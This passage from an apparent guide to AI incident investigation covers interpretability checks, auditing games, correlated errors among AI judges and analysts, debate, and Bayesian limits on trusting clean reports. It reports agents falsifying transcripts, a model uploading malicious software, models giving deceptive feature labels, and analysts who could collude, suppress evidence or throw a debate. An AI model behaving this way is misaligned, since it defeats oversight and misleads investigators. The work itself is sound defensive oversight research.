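A sparse autoencoder can have far more features than people could label by hand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces automated labelling to work in 2023 on individual neurons in GPT-2. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A program collects passages in which the feature is most active.
2. A model reads them and proposes a label, such as "requests for a password".
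3. A model receives the label and some new passages, without the real activations, and predicts how active the feature will be in each.
4. A program compares the predictions with the real activations, for example by calculating their correlation.

The score measures how well the label predicts the feature on the test passages, which is different from whether the label is complete. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on in 100 of 1,000 test passages. In 95 of them an agent logs in with its own password, and in the other five it uses a stolen one. The label "agent logs in with its own password" correctly predicts the 95 and misses the five. The correlation is still

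$$\frac{0.095-0.1\times0.095}{\sqrt{0.1\times0.9\times0.095\times0.905}}\approx 0.97$$

This label would rank among the best, although it leaves out what an investigator would want to know. If the test passages contained no stolen passwords, it would score a perfect 1. Researchers also usually label features using general text, and a label that works there may fail on an agent's logs.

The score also depends on how researchers set up the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labelling pipeline are the main source of variation in such scores. An analyst that could choose its own settings might find some that favour its label, so investigators should fix the settings in advance.

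A dishonest labeller can also get a high score. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025) showed experimentally that models can give features misleading labels that still pass this kind of scoring.

Investigators can learn more from the label's mistakes than from its overall score. A program can list every passage from the incident where the feature was active but, according to the label, should not have been. In the example above, this list would contain the five stolen passwords. A reader would see what the label left out, regardless of whether the omission was mistaken or dishonest.

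NLAs can also score well without producing useful descriptions. When Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs throughout training on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, every test result improved early on. Later, the NLAs became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and which historical period it associated with a text, even though their reconstructions kept improving. The researchers suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have crowded out details useful for an audit.

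A description could also carry information in its wording that a human reader would not notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. The text can still contain false claims. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

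### Checks that do not depend on the analyst's word

If an analyst claims that a feature represents fear of being monitored, investigators can test this by adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the suspect model runs (*steering*) and observing what it does. If the label is right and the feature contributed to the deletion of a monitor, weakening the feature should make the deletion less common. Investigators should also try a random change of the same size, because any disturbance might alter the behaviour.

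Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a request for an odd number. Opus 4.6's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random change. The edited word had no direct connection to odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

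However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment on the public version of the model. In another experiment, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded only about half the time. A failed attempt may mean the description is wrong or the researchers intervened at the wrong layer.

Steering can also create false evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. Investigators should therefore check whether a steered model's behaviour changes as predicted, and should not rely on its confessions.

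Some claims concern beliefs, such as whether the suspect thought it was in a test. Investigators cannot look up the true answer, but they can change things that ought to affect the belief. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, although the model never mentioned suspecting a test. The rate on real conversations was below 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then rewrote prompts from 11 tests to make them more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same in every test, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. These results support using NLAs to compare situations, but they do not show that the model suspected a test in exactly 16% of runs.

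Investigators can also use known-answer tests here, trying the analyst and its tools on models with implanted secrets, such as those in *AuditBench* or the sabotaging models that Treutlein and colleagues trained, and on models without such secrets.

Finally, a second model can label the same features without seeing the first model's labels or knowing what the inquiry is about. A program should choose the passages for both, so that the first model can't control what the second one sees. Investigators can then score both labels on the same test passages and read the ones where the predictions differ. If one model's label is "logins" and the other's is "use of stolen credentials", a few passages should show which is more accurate.

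### Auditing games

Researchers measure how much these tools help by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In the best-known of these games, from 2025, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers first trained it on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the study, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the target to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

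Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. But success in the early versions of this game depended on access to the training data. AI agents that later played it could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the fictional study. In those games, the autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for documents that spelled out the model's motive, which an investigator would rarely have.

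Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave AI auditors no training data. Auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions then referred to known biases of reward models. Even with an NLA, auditors failed at least 85% of the time. If investigators initially thought there was a 50% chance that a model had such a motive, one failed audit should lower their estimate only to about 46%, assuming the auditor never makes false accusations. Ten attempts at a 15% success rate would find the motive at least once about 80% of the time, but someone would have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

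One model with one secret is a narrow test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an agent that found seven of ten implanted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with each model. *AuditBench* is a much broader test, with 56 models. Its AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any guess was right.

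| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that set up prompts for the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
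| Conversation, plus summaries of tests by the auditing agent Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely through text. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on these targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. When targets had stronger training against confessing, these tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. This is discouraging for an inquiry, because investigators most need another source of evidence when a model resists confessing.

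Some gains were much larger than average. One model was secretly biased against AI regulation, and the investigator identified the bias in only one of 16 attempts through conversation. It succeeded in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But two of the text-based tools each succeeded in 15 of 16.

Part of the problem was the investigator, Haiku 4.5, a small model that often ignored useful output or pursued false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and a more capable analyst might narrow it. But training a model narrowly to have one secret may leave unusually clear traces in its activations, so real cases could be harder.

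### Behaviour that nobody planted

Most incidents involve behaviour that developers did not deliberately train into the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for oddities in models' responses to ordinary prompts and changed the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses because of two variable names, "max" and "min". When the researchers' AI investigator renamed the variables "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

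The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict whether such changes would affect the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools.

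One reason is that the tools rarely identified causes. Their output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the resulting behaviour, but NLA descriptions explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where a real connection existed. Analysts had to guess at the connection from seeing both mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing had similar trouble when they used NLAs to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design helped, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

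To find out why a suspect model acted as it did, an investigator should therefore normally use interpretability tools to suggest explanations and counterfactual re-runs to test them. Re-runs are also cheap for simple cases. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully investigating one behaviour at $1–2. Rerunning a long agent task would cost far more.

Activations can still help investigators judge the re-runs. A suspect may notice that someone has edited its transcript and behave better as a result. To check for this, investigators can apply an NLA at the same positions in the original and edited versions and compare how often the descriptions mention a test. If mentions are much more frequent in the edited version, investigators should make the edit more realistic and try again before concluding that their change explains the behaviour.

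## Cross-checking analysts whose errors may be shared

Investigators who doubt one analyst can ask another, but this helps only if the second would notice some of what the first missed. In the Hugging Face inquiry, asking a second analyst made matters worse. The first wrote up the malicious pull request leniently, and the second, which reviewed the write-up, was even more lenient. Both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they probably had many of the same weaknesses.

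### How much a second analyst adds

Suppose two analysts each miss a given fact with probability $p$. Let $X_1$ be 1 if the first analyst misses the fact and 0 if it doesn't, and define $X_2$ in the same way for the second. Each variable has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The product $X_1X_2$ is 1 only if both analysts miss the fact, so the chance of a joint miss is the product's average value, $E[X_1X_2]$. The correlation between the two variables is

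$$r=\frac{E[X_1X_2]-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Rearranging this gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The term $p^2$ is the chance that both analysts would miss the fact by coincidence, and the other term is the extra risk from weaknesses they have in common. If each analyst misses 20% of facts, the results are:

| Correlation $r$ | Both miss the fact | Second analyst catches a fact that the first missed | Both report the fact |
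|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 1 (they always fail together) | 20% | 0% | 80% |

As the correlation between the analysts' errors rises, the analysts agree more often and the investigators learn less from their agreement. Two analysts that always make the same errors never disagree, and neither do two perfect analysts, so investigators cannot tell from agreement alone which kind they have.

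Shared errors also make investigators underestimate how much the analysts have missed. Suppose a record contains 100 incriminating facts and two analysts each find 80 of them. If their errors are independent, they should have about 64 facts in common. Investigators can then estimate the total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of facts both found, which gives the correct total of 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they would have 72 in common, and the estimate would be 89. Together they would have found 88, so investigators would think that one fact was still missing when 12 were.

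### Programs that failed together

Engineers who build critical software have used a similar safeguard called *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. It used 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran every version on a million more.

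Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 joint failures. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities often failed together too. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases.

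Knight and Leveson pointed out that their result came from a single application and did not show that N-version programming was useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent the faults that cause such joint failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They obtained 48 working versions from five agent systems, in three programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake, which agents from several companies made in all three languages.

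Voting still helped by removing errors that only one version made, but it kept errors that versions shared. When Ron and colleagues combined the versions in every group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. But at least 5% of the groups failed exactly 419 times, probably because two of their three members shared a fault.

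### Language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

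Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for the agreement two accurate models would reach anyway:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would do so. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

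To work out what such similarity costs a panel, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar r$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and many items were ambiguous. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not share, which is different from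 overlooking a theft of credentials. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that even 32 judges provided only about two effective votes on similar data.

Recent models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

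Much weaker models shared few of these errors. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small openly available one was 0.07. This can make a mediocre second reader more useful than an excellent one. For analysts with different error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two frontier judges that are each wrong in 8% of cases, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases. Replacing one of them with a small model that is wrong in 34% of cases, and whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the remaining judge's, would lower that to about 3.6%. But the two judges would then disagree in about 35% of cases instead of 6%, and someone would have to settle each disagreement. A weak second judge is therefore most useful for checking a short list of important findings.

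Agreement between models is still evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models gave a unanimous answer that was marked wrong on only six of 198 science problems, and only four of those answers were actually shared errors. Each of the four came from a convention or assumption the models shared. AI analysts reading a log might similarly share the assumption that approval from other agents counts as permission.

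### Why honest errors reveal little about collusion

If two analysts decide to hide the same fact, whether by agreement or independently, they fail together, as in the last row of the table. The result is worse than that row suggests, because each analyst's miss rate for the facts they want to hide rises from 20% to close to 100%, and together they miss nearly all of them.

The correlation between analysts' ordinary mistakes is weak evidence about whether they would deliberately hide the same facts, because ordinary mistakes have other causes, such as long passages and unfamiliar code names. Suppose a record contains 1,000 incriminating facts. Two analysts both deliberately hide the ten most serious, and each independently misses 20% of the other 990. The correlation between their misses across all 1,000 facts is only about 0.04, and even investigators who knew every true answer would conclude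 from this that the analysts were almost independent.

Hossain and colleagues showed how a measured correlation can mislead. They kept ten judges' votes unchanged but reversed the correct answer on some examples, choosing ones where judges with a shared bias had voted for the original answer, so that those votes became wrong. Reversing the answers to 20% of the examples lowered the measured correlation from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. Yet decisions backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were right only 79% of the time.

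The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows how much a motive can matter. When a false label protected Claude's refusals, the error rate was 74.4% for Opus 4.8 and 85.6% for Mythos Preview. If their answers were paired, both would have been wrong in at least 60% of pairs, whatever the correlation between their errors. When the consequence was reversed, Opus 4.8's error rate was 3.3%, so both could have been wrong in at most 3.3% of pairs. Known-answer tests should therefore include facts that the analysts might want to hide, as well as facts that are hard to find.

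Such tests cannot rule out very rare collusion. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Two analysts that would collude only over one decisive passage in an inquiry pose a similar problem, because they could behave honestly in every test.

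### Choosing how the analysts differ

Investigators can make a second opinion more independent in several ways, which they can combine:

| Arrangement | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysts that cannot communicate | Copying, persuasion and explicit coordination | Shared errors and a shared wish to protect the suspect |
| Models from different developers | Loyalty to one developer's models or values | Errors that most capable models make |
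| One analyst assigned to refute another | Weak arguments that nobody has challenged | Both analysts preferring the same false answer |
| Repetition by an outside party | Pressure from the developer, and mistakes in its procedure | Use of the same records, questions or AI analysts |

Separating the analysts takes little effort, and investigators should always do it at first. Each analyst works in a new conversation, without access to the other's files or report. But this prevents only agreement that comes from contact between analysts. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of models that could see one another's answers with groups that could not. Hiding the answers removed most of the consensus when the models replied in chat mode. In reasoning mode, it made little difference on a well-known problem, which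 the models may have recognised. On an altered version of the problem, the reasoning models agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong.

Analysts can also share an error because investigators asked them the same question. The analysts in the Hugging Face sweep for deception all worked from a definition that did not lead them to the falsified transcripts, and ten more analysts using it might have missed them too. It helps to have different people write the analysts' instructions. One analyst could look for deception while another, who doesn't know what the inquiry is about, lists every command whose recorded result looks impossible.

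Using **models from different developers** helps more against a shared motive than against honest error. The frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges shared about as many errors across companies as within one. In the labelling experiment, however, other companies' models were much less likely to protect Claude's refusals. Investigators should therefore use a second developer's model to guard against a shared motive, but should not assume that it will catch the first model's honest mistakes.

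An outside party can check decisions the developer made before the analysis began, such as which transcripts to supply. The Hugging Face investigators did this when they found that OpenAI's early selection left out most of the relevant activity. But they still used OpenAI's records and model, so when they and OpenAI's researchers both concluded that agents had rarely tried to deceive people, the agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been with separate records and analysts. An outside team repeating an analysis should start from the raw logs, use a different model, and write its findings before reading the developer's.

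### Debate between analysts

Investigators can also use *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person or another model decides between them. Researchers hope that the side defending the truth can expose the other side's mistakes, including ones the judge could not have found alone. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer that may be false.

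*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but that judges who heard only a single consultant became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. This is a reason not to let one persuasive analyst write the only account of an incident.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% after hearing a single consultant. They did nearly as well as in debate when they heard a consultant for each side, neither of whom saw the other's arguments. Either the debaters did not refute each other properly or the judges did not benefit from the refutations. Investigators could therefore get much of the advantage of debate by asking one analyst for the best evidence that the agent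 meant to deceive and another for the best evidence that it did not.

The largest recent test with people had less impressive results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single consultant left it at about 50%.

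When AI judges were given no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could have been chance. An inquiry that replaces its human judge with a weaker model may therefore lose the benefit of debate.

In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues note that debate helped more consistently when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Otherwise, it often did no better than letting the judge answer directly. An inquiry resembles the first case, because the analysts have read the logs and the people judging the analysts mostly haven't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites a finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate without further training helps only if the critic can classify answers better than the judge.

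More recent work has used debate to train models. The same paper found that training with debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how the judge rewarded them. But Carro and colleagues report that another team found debaters trained on mathematical problems also learned to exploit the judge. Investigators using a debater trained this way would need to test whether it had become better at finding errors or only at winning debates.

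These experiments gave the debaters no shared reason to mislead the judge. Debaters in an inquiry might have one, for example if both wanted to protect the suspect. If they could choose their positions, they would both argue that it was innocent, and the judge would hear no opposition. Carro and colleagues assigned positions and required each debater to keep to a consistent line, partly to keep them from converging on the same answer.

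Assigning analysts opposing positions ensures that one of them accuses the suspect, but the accuser can still lose on purpose. It might cite a weak passage and ignore a decisive one, and the judge would then see the innocent explanation win what looked like a fair contest. The two analysts' errors would again be completely correlated, and this may be harder to notice than when they submit identical reports.

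Investigators can check for shared errors by having the analysts debate cases where the suspect is known to be guilty, and recording whether the accuser finds the decisive evidence. They should run each case again with the debaters' roles reversed. If accusations fail on these cases whichever analyst makes them, a finding of innocence from the same debaters is weak evidence of innocence. A person with access to the logs should also be able to introduce evidence that neither side mentioned.

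### What compilers show about independent checks

Software security offers a precise example of using one tool to check another. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to certain programs. It also recognises its own source code and adds the attack to any new copy of the compiler it builds. Reading the source code does not reveal the attack, which exists only in the compiled program.

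Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out a way to detect this with a second compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler normally builds itself, the check has three steps:

1. Investigators use the second compiler to compile the suspect's source code.
2. They use the resulting program, which is itself a compiler, to compile the same source code again.
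3. They compare this final program with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The program from the first step will usually differ from the suspect, because two compilers translate the same code in different ways. But it should behave as the source code specifies, so when it compiles that source code, it should produce exactly what an uncompromised copy of the suspect would. If the final program matches the suspect, the suspect contains no attack that is absent from its source code.

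The second compiler can be slow and have faults, provided it compiles this source code correctly and does not contain the same attack. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to defeat the check. People must still read the source code, because the check does not detect an attack written openly in it.

Several of the conditions that make this work do not hold for AI analysts:

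- **An exact expected result.** Given the same source code and settings, an honest compiler should produce the same program every time. Two honest analysts will describe the same log in different words, and one may describe it differently on a second reading. A difference between reports does not prove tampering, and broad agreement leaves room for an omission.
- **A second tool without the same fault.** Someone can write a simple compiler without using the suspect one. Language models often learn from similar text and make similar mistakes, and two of them may want to protect the suspect without anyone having corrupted them.
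- **A simple tool that can do the whole job.** A slow compiler can still handle a complicated program correctly. A weak analyst may be unable to follow what a capable suspect did, however much time it has.
- **Readable source code.** A matching compiler lets people rely on code they can inspect. An AI model has no equivalent text that sets out how it will judge a log.

Parts of an inquiry can come closer to these conditions. If an analyst claims that an agent used 14 stolen passwords, two programmers can separately write programs that extract every login from the raw log, then compare the lists entry by entry. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that both programs may mishandle the same awkward cases, but a person can inspect their code. No such exact comparison can test the judgement that the agent knew the passwords were stolen.

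### Settling disagreements

When analysts disagree, adding more of them and accepting the majority view can discard a correct answer if many make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the correct model.

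More elaborate ways of counting the judges' votes do not solve the problem. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their typical errors. Even with the correct answers available, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Voting is particularly unsuitable when investigators are looking for rare misconduct. Suppose again that two analysts each miss 20% of incriminating facts, and that their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If investigators keep only what both analysts report, they find 72% of the facts, fewer than the 80% one analyst would find alone. If they follow up everything either analyst reports, they find 88%. They will have more false alarms to check, but someone should check the logs even if only one analyst makes a serious accusation.

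Asking the analysts to agree can also hide the right answer. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three AI judges to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven that did not have to agree and all ran on the same model, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it in 16.5% of cases, while those with the wrong answer corrected it in 8.6%. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion between different models may therefore help, but investigators should save each analyst's original report before the discussion starts.

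To settle a disagreement, investigators should reduce it to a specific claim and then look for the part of the record that bears on it. For the malicious pull request, the claim was that the agent had permission. Ten analysts repeating this claim would not have helped to settle it, but anyone who traced the permission to its source would have found that it came from the attackers' own message board.

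The person who checks should read the passage before seeing either analyst's argument. If the record settles the claim, investigators should correct every summary and count that relied on the wrong version. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for correcting them all at once. In its model, agents keep updating a shared record by copying the majority of a few earlier entries, so a few corrected entries can soon disappear among the wrong ones. If 14 of 16 entries start out wrong, a 95% chance of lasting recovery requires 23 random corrections. Gupta notes that, where possible, it is better to read the authoritative source once and copy the answer to every entry. An inquiry that keeps its raw logs can usually do this.

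Two analysts may agree on everything an agent did but disagree about its motive, and rereading the record may not settle the disagreement. Investigators then need to re-run the suspect model in a situation where the two explanations predict different behaviour. If they cannot run it, they should report both explanations and the evidence for each.

Once investigators know which analyst was wrong, they should look for the same mistake elsewhere in its work. People also need to read a random sample of the passages that both analysts marked as harmless, because an error that both make will not show up as a disagreement.

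## Reaching a finding and stating how far it can be trusted

Investigators eventually have to say what the suspect model did and how sure they are. Showing that a model misbehaved is usually easier than showing that it did not.

In the inquiry into its own incidents, Anthropic published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software, so anyone can check that accusation. Its finding that nothing else as serious had happened is much harder to check. The July search had overlooked some transcripts from tests with internet access and so missed the fourth incident. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

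The second search was far broader, but its result still depends on Claude recognising and reporting misconduct by other Claude models. It found the four known incidents again, which serves as a small known-answer test. By the earlier calculation for planted cases, finding all four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. Those four were probably also easier to find than unfamiliar incidents, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

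In another test, Anthropic tried out new monitors that read chains of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation persuaded them. Investigators also cannot count on victims to report what a search misses. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

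An analyst's claim that it found misbehaviour is easier to check than its report that nothing happened. If an analyst claims that an agent stole a password at a certain point in the transcript, someone can read that passage and judge the claim without relying on the analyst's honesty or the quality of its search. Anyone who doubts a report that nothing happened has to repeat the search or read a sample, and a sample can easily miss a rare act.

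Incriminating records can be false too. The Hugging Face agents falsified commands in their transcripts to look innocent, but the same technique could make it look as if an agent had run a harmful command when it hadn't. An agent could also have posted an attack plan on the message board under another agent's name.

Investigators therefore need to check that an incriminating passage is genuine. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had to take steps to set up the false commands, and those steps were visible in their transcripts. Investigators who suspect a forgery can look for such steps earlier in the transcript. They can also look for effects of the alleged act in records that the agent could not change, such as logs on the machine it supposedly attacked.

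### How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 30% chance that the suspect hid serious misconduct. An honest analyst would find such misconduct 80% of the time. It never raises a false alarm, which is a reasonable simplification if people check every accusation before accepting it. A guilty model then has a 20% chance of getting a clean report, while an innocent one always gets one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hidden misconduct after a clean report is

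$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.7\times1}\approx 0.08$$

Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the analyst would suppress the evidence. It reports misconduct only if it is willing to and also finds it, which has a probability of $0.75\times0.8=0.6$. A guilty model therefore gets a clean report 40% of the time, and the probability after one is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.4}{0.3\times0.4+0.7\times1}\approx 0.15$$

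If the analyst is certain to suppress the evidence, it will submit a clean report whatever the model did, so the report leaves the probability at 30%.

For a starting probability $\pi$, a detection rate $d$ and a chance of suppression $c$, the result is

$$P(\text{misconduct}\mid\text{clean report})=\frac{\pi\,[1-d(1-c)]}{1-\pi d(1-c)}$$

In this example, making the analyst more skilled helps less than making sure it is honest. An analyst that finds everything but has a 25% chance of suppressing what it finds leaves the probability at about 10%, which is slightly worse than with an honest analyst that misses a fifth of cases.

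A second clean report helps, but how much depends on whether the two analysts would suppress the same evidence:

| Who reported finding nothing | Chance of this if the model is guilty | Probability of hidden misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One honest analyst | 20% | 8% |
| One analyst with a 25% chance of suppression | 40% | 15% |
| Two such analysts that would either both suppress the evidence or both report what they find | 28% | 11% |
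| Two such analysts that are fully independent | 16% | 6% |
| One analyst that is certain to suppress the evidence | 100% | 30% |

The third row assumes that the two analysts' honest mistakes are independent, which is optimistic if they are copies of one model. Even under that assumption, adding more copies could not lower the probability below about 10%, because there would still be a 25% chance that all of them were hiding the evidence.

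### Where the numbers would come from

All three inputs are hard to estimate. Investigators could base the starting probability on how often similar incidents turned out to involve concealment, but there are few published cases, and companies and researchers chose which ones to publish. The result depends heavily on this starting probability. With a 25% chance of suppression, a clean report lowers a starting probability of 10% to about 4%, and one of 50% to about 29%.

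Known-answer tests can give a detection rate if the planted cases resemble what the suspect did. Investigators do not know what it did, so they have to guess how subtle to make the planted cases. Anthropic's monitors missed the most serious incident but caught the others, and an average detection rate across all of them would have hidden this.

The chance of suppression is the hardest to estimate because it can depend on what the analyst thinks will happen after a truthful report, as it did in the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues. A rate measured in tests may therefore not apply to the inquiry itself.

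Investigators should therefore report a range. If they know only that the chance of suppression is between zero and 50%, a clean report in the original example leaves a probability between 8% and 20%. Readers with more or less confidence in the analyst can then see how much that changes the finding.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a finding only if they know who checked it. Wijk and colleagues distinguish exact quotations from paraphrases of the agents' reasoning, and they write "OpenAI stated" before claims from the company. They also warn that AI analysts compiled some anecdotes that the investigators could not fully verify. Marking each of these anecdotes where it appears would help readers even more, because a general warning leaves them equally unsure about everything.

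Claims that something rarely happened need the most detail. Investigators could write that an AI analyst searched about 1,300 transcripts for deception and flagged few serious cases, rather than that agents rarely tried to deceive people. They should add how many unflagged passages people read, how those readers chose the passages and what they found, or say that nobody read any.

A report should also describe the data that investigators did not have. In the Hugging Face case, some agents exchanged files through outside services, and the copy of the message board did not include these exchanges. Agents had also found other places to leave messages in OpenAI's software repository. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication in the repository. Wijk and colleagues say this fits their own understanding, but they did not investigate it carefully. Without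 that caveat, readers might have mistaken the company's estimate for an independent measurement.

Finally, readers need to know who could remove material. The Hugging Face report has a note in brackets where OpenAI removed information about how the main model had been trained and used. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without marking it.

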